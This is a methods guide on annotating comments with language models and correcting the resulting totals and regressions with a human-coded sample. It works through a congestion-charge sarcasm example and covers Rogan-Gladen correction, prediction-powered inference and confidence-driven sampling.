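Coders should fill in the four fields in order, starting with sarcasm. For the flood comment, they might enter "sarcastic", "city government", "against" and "contempt". Even if the project has fixed its target in advance, the form should let them record that the comment attacks someone else. The model should get the same questions and context as the coders, or the comparison will mix differences in judgement with differences in the task.

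In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) let student coders mark sentences from TED talks as "ambiguous" and had them name the categories they were torn between. When the researchers gave language models the same option, they found no overlap in the sentences marked ambiguous and left the category out of their results. The students sometimes confused the target of an evaluation with its source, and disagreed over whether to label the explicit or the implied meaning. A short list of reasons (missing context, unclear target, possible sarcasm, or several emotions that fit) might therefore be more useful than a list of competing labels. Each field needs its own "ambiguous" option, since a comment can have a clear stance and an unclear emotion.

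The team should draw the double-coded sample at random from the whole corpus, before anyone looks at the model's confidence. It can use one part of the sample to improve the prompt but must keep another for the final test. If sarcasm is rare, the team can add comments that are more likely to be sarcastic, as long as it records how it chose them. The two coders should discuss their differences only after both have finished, and the file should keep their original labels beside the agreed one. If a third coder labeled about 100 of the comments, the team could also run the alternative annotator test.

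People can then review the uncertain and disputed comments in the rest of the corpus, but they also need to audit the confident, undisputed labels. If the model confidently labels 40,000 comments "not sarcastic", and coders who can't see the model's labels find 9 sarcastic ones in a random 300, the estimated error rate is 3%. That is about 1,200 missed comments, with a plausible range of roughly 600 to 2,200. Even if the coders found none, the rate could still be about 1%, or 400 comments. The team should audit each language and mixed comments separately, since a low overall error rate could hide a high one in code-switched comments. If one group has too many errors, people can code more of it by hand or use the audited sample to correct the totals statistically.

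## Correcting results with a human-coded sample

A team that has coded a random sample of comments blind can use it to correct the totals as well as to judge the model. The totals may need correcting even when most of the labels are right.

### A change of opinion that never happened

Suppose a researcher tracks comments about a new congestion charge over two weeks. In both weeks, 60% of the comments are against the charge, including all the sarcastic ones. Sarcastic comments make up 10% of the total in week one and 30% in week two, after a minister's clumsy speech prompts jokes. The model labels each comment "against" or "not against", and it mislabels 5% of the sincere comments and half of the sarcastic ones.

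| | Week one: share of comments | Week one: model answers "against" | Week two: share of comments | Week two: model answers "against" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic, against | 10% | 5.0% | 30% | 15.0% |
| Sincere, against | 50% | 47.5% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Sincere, not against | 40% | 2.0% | 40% | 2.0% |
| Total | 100% | 54.5% | 100% | 45.5% |

The researcher would report that opposition fell nine points and lost its majority, although only the tone of the comments changed. The model labels 90.5% of the comments correctly in week one and 81.5% in week two, levels of accuracy that many researchers would accept.

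Collecting more comments makes the mistaken result look more certain. With 10,000 comments a week, the standard error of the change (the typical size of a chance error) is 0.7 points, so a fall of nine points would easily pass a test of statistical significance.

### How often label errors change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with real data. It used 37 labelling tasks from published social science datasets, including stance, emotion, hate speech and humour. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

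The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another. For instance, they compared Conservative manifestos with Labour ones, and tweets containing the word "Trump" with tweets without it. They ran each test once with human labels and once with each set of model labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched at the usual 5% significance threshold.

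GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed and reversed the direction of another 4%. Baumann and colleagues average the first figure with the sum of the other two, which gives an overall risk of 31%. The risk was 50% for the smallest models, only slightly below the 53% for random labels.

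High accuracy reduced the risk of wrong conclusions but did not remove it. On one task, a model with an F1 of 0.96 still led to them 16% of the time. Even when GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in the right direction, its estimated size was off by about 40% on average.

Some of these errors are less serious than they sound. If a difference is just significant with human labels but just misses significance with the model's labels, the study counts that as a wrong conclusion, even though the two estimates may be nearly identical. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they remained frequent far from it. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so 31% is not an estimate for current models.

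The study also shows how easily a dishonest researcher could get a desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

### Correcting with known error rates

The oldest correction reverses the prevalence identity. If a researcher knows the model's miss rate and false alarm rate, she can solve the identity for the true share:

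true share = (estimated share − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one that flags cases and non-cases at the same rate.

In the congestion charge example, the false alarm rate is 5% in both weeks. The miss rate is 12.5% in week one but 27.5% in week two, because more of the opposition is sarcastic. With these rates, the formula recovers the truth:

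week one: (0.545 − 0.05) / 0.825 = 0.60

week two: (0.455 − 0.05) / 0.675 = 0.60

To save work, the researcher might instead code one sample from both weeks together and use its average miss rate of 20% for each:

week one: (0.545 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.66

week two: (0.455 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.54

The correction has increased the false fall from nine points to twelve. The average over the two weeks is still exactly 60%, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

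Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, therefore apply the formula within each group, using that group's error rates. They allow overall error rates only if the researcher can assume that the model errs equally often in every group. A rise in sarcasm or a difference in language is a good reason to doubt that assumption.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined the same problem with models that mark other models' answers as right or wrong. In one set of simulations comparing two models, the marker had a J of 0.3 for one model's answers and a higher J for the other's. When the gap in J reached 0.3, correcting both models' results with the same error rates gave a worse comparison than not correcting them. In one case using real exam questions, correcting with shared rates gave a confident estimate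 that the better model was worse.

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each group and reporting the difference. In the congestion charge example, J is 0.825 in week one and 0.675 in week two, which would be a warning. But similar values are not enough to justify using the same error rates for both groups, because a model that misses 10% and falsely flags 20% one week, then misses 20% and falsely flags 10% the next, has a J of 0.7 both times.

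A low J also makes the corrected figure unstable, because dividing by a small number magnifies sampling error. In Kotte's tests, Zephyr missed 72.9% of offensive tweets and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others, giving a J of 0.24. Correcting its total would multiply the sampling error in the estimated share by about four.

Having too few coded examples of either class causes similar problems. Edwards and colleagues correct the results of a rapid HIV test, which was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women. The corrected figure is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false alarm rate was estimated from only 32 people without HIV. With other combinations of rates, the formula can return a share below 0% or above 100%.

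### Adding the average difference

A newer method needs no error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, compare people and the model directly on the coded sample. For a simple share, it works like this:

1. The model labels all the comments.
2. People code a random sample of them.
3. For each coded comment, the researcher subtracts the model's label from the human one, counting "against" as 1 and "not against" as 0.
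4. She adds the average difference to the model's share for all the comments.

corrected share = model's share among all comments + average of (human label − model label) in the sample

Suppose people code 400 comments from week two, and the sample matches the full collection exactly. The model misses 66 opposing comments and wrongly labels 8 others "against". It therefore underestimates opposition by (66 − 8) / 400, or 14.5 points, and adding this to its estimate of 45.5% gives 60%. In week one, the correction would be 5.5 points. As with error rates, a researcher who wants to compare the weeks needs a separate sample from each.

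The method works for any model, however biased, as long as the human-coded comments represent the rest and the team didn't use those 400 comments to improve its prompt. If it did, the differences between the model's labels and the human ones would probably be too small, which would make the correction too small as well.

A real sample will not match the collection exactly, so the corrected share has a standard error:

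standard error = √(variance of the differences / coded comments + variance of the model's labels / all comments)

With tens of thousands of comments, the second term is negligible. In week two, the model misses 16.5% of all comments and wrongly flags 2%, so the variance of the differences is 0.185 − 0.145², or about 0.164. Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.0 points. The 400 human labels alone would give √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 2.45 points.

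The model saves the least work in the week with the most sarcasm. People would have to code about 585 comments from that week to reach a standard error of 2.0 points without it, so it adds the equivalent of about 185 labels. In week one, where it makes fewer errors, the standard error is 1.5 points and the model adds the equivalent of about 640 labels.

With 400 coded comments from each week, the estimated change in opinion would be close to zero, with a margin of about five points either way. This is much less misleading than confidently reporting a fall of nine points, but it is imprecise enough that the researcher would detect a real shift of five points only about half the time.

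Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, for yes-or-no labels, this method is more precise in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen formula. In week two, the formula would have a standard error of 2.8 points with the same 400 comments, even with that week's own error rates. The researcher would do better to use the human labels alone than to use the formula.

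### How much weight to give the model

Prediction-powered inference can also do worse than the human labels alone if the model is bad enough. A model that mislabelled 30% of the comments on each side would raise the standard error to 2.7 points. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this by giving the model an adjustable weight, λ:

corrected share = human share in the sample + λ × (model's share among all comments − model's share in the sample)

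At λ = 1, this is the same as the basic method, and at λ = 0 it does not use the model. The software estimates the best value from the data. In week two, the best λ is about 0.65, which lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. Using the model then improves precision as much as adding about 315 labels would. For yes-or-no labels, Chen and colleagues show that in large samples no other method can be more precise without further information about the comments.

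Researchers can correct results for more than two labels by treating each label as a yes-or-no question. With the basic method, the corrected shares of "favour", "against" and "none" still add up to 100%. The method also works for emotions, but if a rare emotion appears only two or three times among 400 coded comments, its corrected share will be very uncertain.

### Regressions and design-based supervised learning

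Researchers often want to explain the labels as well as count them. For example, they might use a regression to test whether opposition to the charge depends on a commenter's district, controlling for date and language. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for this called design-based supervised learning.

The researcher first decides how likely each comment is to go to a human coder. A separate statistical model then learns from the coded comments to predict the human label, using the LLM's label and other information such as the date. To keep the predictions independent, the software splits the comments into groups and predicts each group's labels from the coded comments in the others. It then calculates a corrected value for every comment:

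corrected value = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of coding

For comments that nobody coded, the second part is zero, so the corrected value equals the prediction. The researcher runs her regression on the corrected values instead of the labels.

Suppose each comment has a 1% chance of being human-coded, and one coded comment has a predicted value of 0.2 and a human label of 1. Its corrected value is 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.01, which is 80.2. This is the right value to use in an average because the comment represents about a hundred others, though it is meaningless as a label for that comment.

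Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. For 17 of them, they used labels from an older model, Flan-UL2, to estimate how common each label was. The table gives results for four of these 17. Each has about 500 texts, and people had coded 100 of them. "Typical error" is in percentage points.

| Task | Model's accuracy | How often the raw labels' 95% interval contained the true share | Typical error: raw labels | Typical error: human labels only | Typical error: design-based method |
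|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 78% | 0.6% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70% | 67% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Figurative language | 64% | 41% | 6.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Hate speech | 36% | 17% | 10.1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The corrected intervals contained the true share 94% to 96% of the time on all four tasks. The correction was only modestly better than using the human labels alone, and barely better for hate speech, where the model was usually wrong. On emotion, the model's uncorrected labels gave the most accurate estimates on average, but their intervals were too narrow and missed the true share about a third of the time.

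*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) compared the design-based method with prediction-powered inference. The design-based method usually had lower error, but its estimates were erratic on some data. The researchers found no property of the data that predicted this, but they suggest that dividing by small probabilities may be the cause.

Egami and colleagues' method applies when the label is the outcome variable in a regression. A study of whether sarcastic comments attract more likes uses the label as a predictor, so it needs a different correction. Fang and colleagues list software for both situations.

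### Choosing which comments to code

A simple random sample is the easiest to analyse, but it may contain too few sarcastic, ironic or code-switched comments. If 5% of the comments mix languages, a sample of 400 will include about 20 of them. The estimated share of mixed-language comments that express opposition would then have a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Coding 150 mixed-language comments would reduce the standard error to about four points.

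Researchers can therefore sample some groups more heavily if they know each comment's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. Suppose week two has 50,000 comments and the researcher has a rough way to flag possible sarcasm, such as a second prompt. It flags 80% of the sarcastic comments and 10% of the sincere ones. People then code 200 flagged comments and 200 unflagged ones.

| | Comments | Coded | Chance of selection | Average human-minus-model difference |
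|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as possibly sarcastic | 15,500 | 200 | 1.3% | 38.5 points |
| Not flagged | 34,500 | 200 | 0.6% | 3.7 points |

Flagged comments make up 31% of the collection, so the correction is 0.31 × 38.5 + 0.69 × 3.7, or 14.5 points again. The standard error falls from 2.0 to 1.8 points with the same amount of coding, because more of the coding goes to the comments where the model's errors vary most.

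If the researcher averaged all 400 differences without the weights, the correction would be 21.1 points, and she would report opposition of 66.6%. Coding only the flagged comments would also give a wrong estimate, about 57.4% however many she coded, because the errors in the other comments would remain. Every comment needs some chance of selection, including those that look easy.

Sampling by language works the same way, and a team can combine the two by dividing comments into, say, English, Hindi and mixed, and then splitting each group by the sarcasm flag. If the team only wants an overall total, it needs few coded comments from a small language group, but comparing languages requires a reasonably large sample from each.

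### Letting the model's confidence guide the sample

*Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach with confidence-driven inference. The LLM labels each text and gives a probability that the label is correct. As people code the first batches, the method fits a small statistical model to predict the LLM's errors from these probabilities. Texts with a higher predicted error are then more likely to go to a coder. The final estimate weights each coded text to account for its chance of selection and adjusts the LLM's influence with λ, as in *PPI++*.

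In one test, the researchers used 2,300 news headlines about global warming to check whether headlines with words such as "expert" or "proven" were more likely to agree that warming is a serious concern. According to the human labels, they were less likely to agree, but according to GPT-4o's labels alone, they were more likely. GPT-4o agreed with people better on this task (kappa of 0.57) than on the study's other two, politeness and political bias.

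With 500 human labels, confidence-driven inference estimated the stance result about as precisely as 1,000 human labels alone would have. A simpler method, which chose texts at random and gave GPT-4o's labels full weight, gained only 14%. On one of the politeness questions, confidence-driven inference gained 30%, while the simpler method was less precise than human labels alone. These comparisons do not show how much of the advantage came from choosing texts by confidence, because the simpler method also lacked the adjustable weight.

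This approach is safer than sending coders only the comments the model is unsure about, because confident labels still have some chance of review. But sarcasm can make the estimate vary widely from sample to sample, even though it is right on average. If a model confidently takes mock praise literally, the comment might have a 0.2% chance of selection. If it is selected, it counts as 500 comments and can move the estimate sharply. Baumann and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing 10% of the sample without regard to confidence.

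### False positives and missed effects

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 combinations of sampling, correction and model choice. When they used human labels where they had them and the model's labels elsewhere, without correction, they got false positives in 30% to 38% of the cases where there was no real difference. Confidence-driven inference lowered this rate to about the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also lowered it considerably.

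However, the corrected analyses missed real differences more often than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Most of this increase comes from accounting for uncertainty in the labels. Treating thousands of uncorrected guesses as facts easily produces significant results, whether or not they are true, while a corrected analysis with 100 human labels is often inconclusive.

With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any of the corrections. This is surprising because, in theory, a well-tuned correction should be at least as precise as the human labels it uses. But the theory holds only for large samples, and many of the labels were rare because Baumann and colleagues had split tasks with up to 48 categories into yes-or-no questions. Their collections also had at most 10,000 texts, so 1,000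 labels covered at least a tenth of each. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that choosing texts by confidence can be worse than choosing them at random if the confidence scores are poor.

A team with a human-coded sample can calculate the result from the human labels alone, without any more coding, and publish it beside the corrected one. The team should decide in advance which is the main result, or it will be tempted to choose the one that is statistically significant.

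### What correction cannot repair

This method corrects totals and regression estimates but not individual labels. After week two, the researcher knows that about 60% of the comments are against the charge, but not which of the comments labelled "not against" are sarcastic opposition. She still can't use the labels to pick out angry commenters for interviews or to find typical examples of support.

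Every method described here also treats the human labels as correct, so it passes on the coders' errors. Suppose the coders miss a fifth of the sarcasm in both weeks and make no other mistakes. The corrected estimates would be 58% in week one and 54% in week two, showing a four-point fall that did not happen. The standard errors would not reflect this error, because they measure only chance variation. Coding more comments would narrow the interval around the wrong estimate, but using coders who know the local expressions would bring the estimate closer to the truth. If the study is about what commenters felt, the labels may be wrong even when readers agree perfectly, and no correction can fix that.

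A correction also applies only to the set of comments and the model it was calculated for. If sarcasm fell back to 10% in week three and the researcher reused the week-two correction, she would add 14.5 points to 54.5% and report opposition of 69%. A new topic, platform or running joke can change the error rates just as much, so each needs a new sample. Gligorić and colleagues caution against using their method when the texts change over time and the coded sample no longer represents them.

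Changing the model has the same effect, and a provider can change it without the researchers' knowledge by updating the model under the same name. If the researchers relabel the whole collection with the new model, they can keep the human labels and recalculate how the model's labels differ from them. If they use the new model only for new comments, people have to code a fresh sample of those comments.
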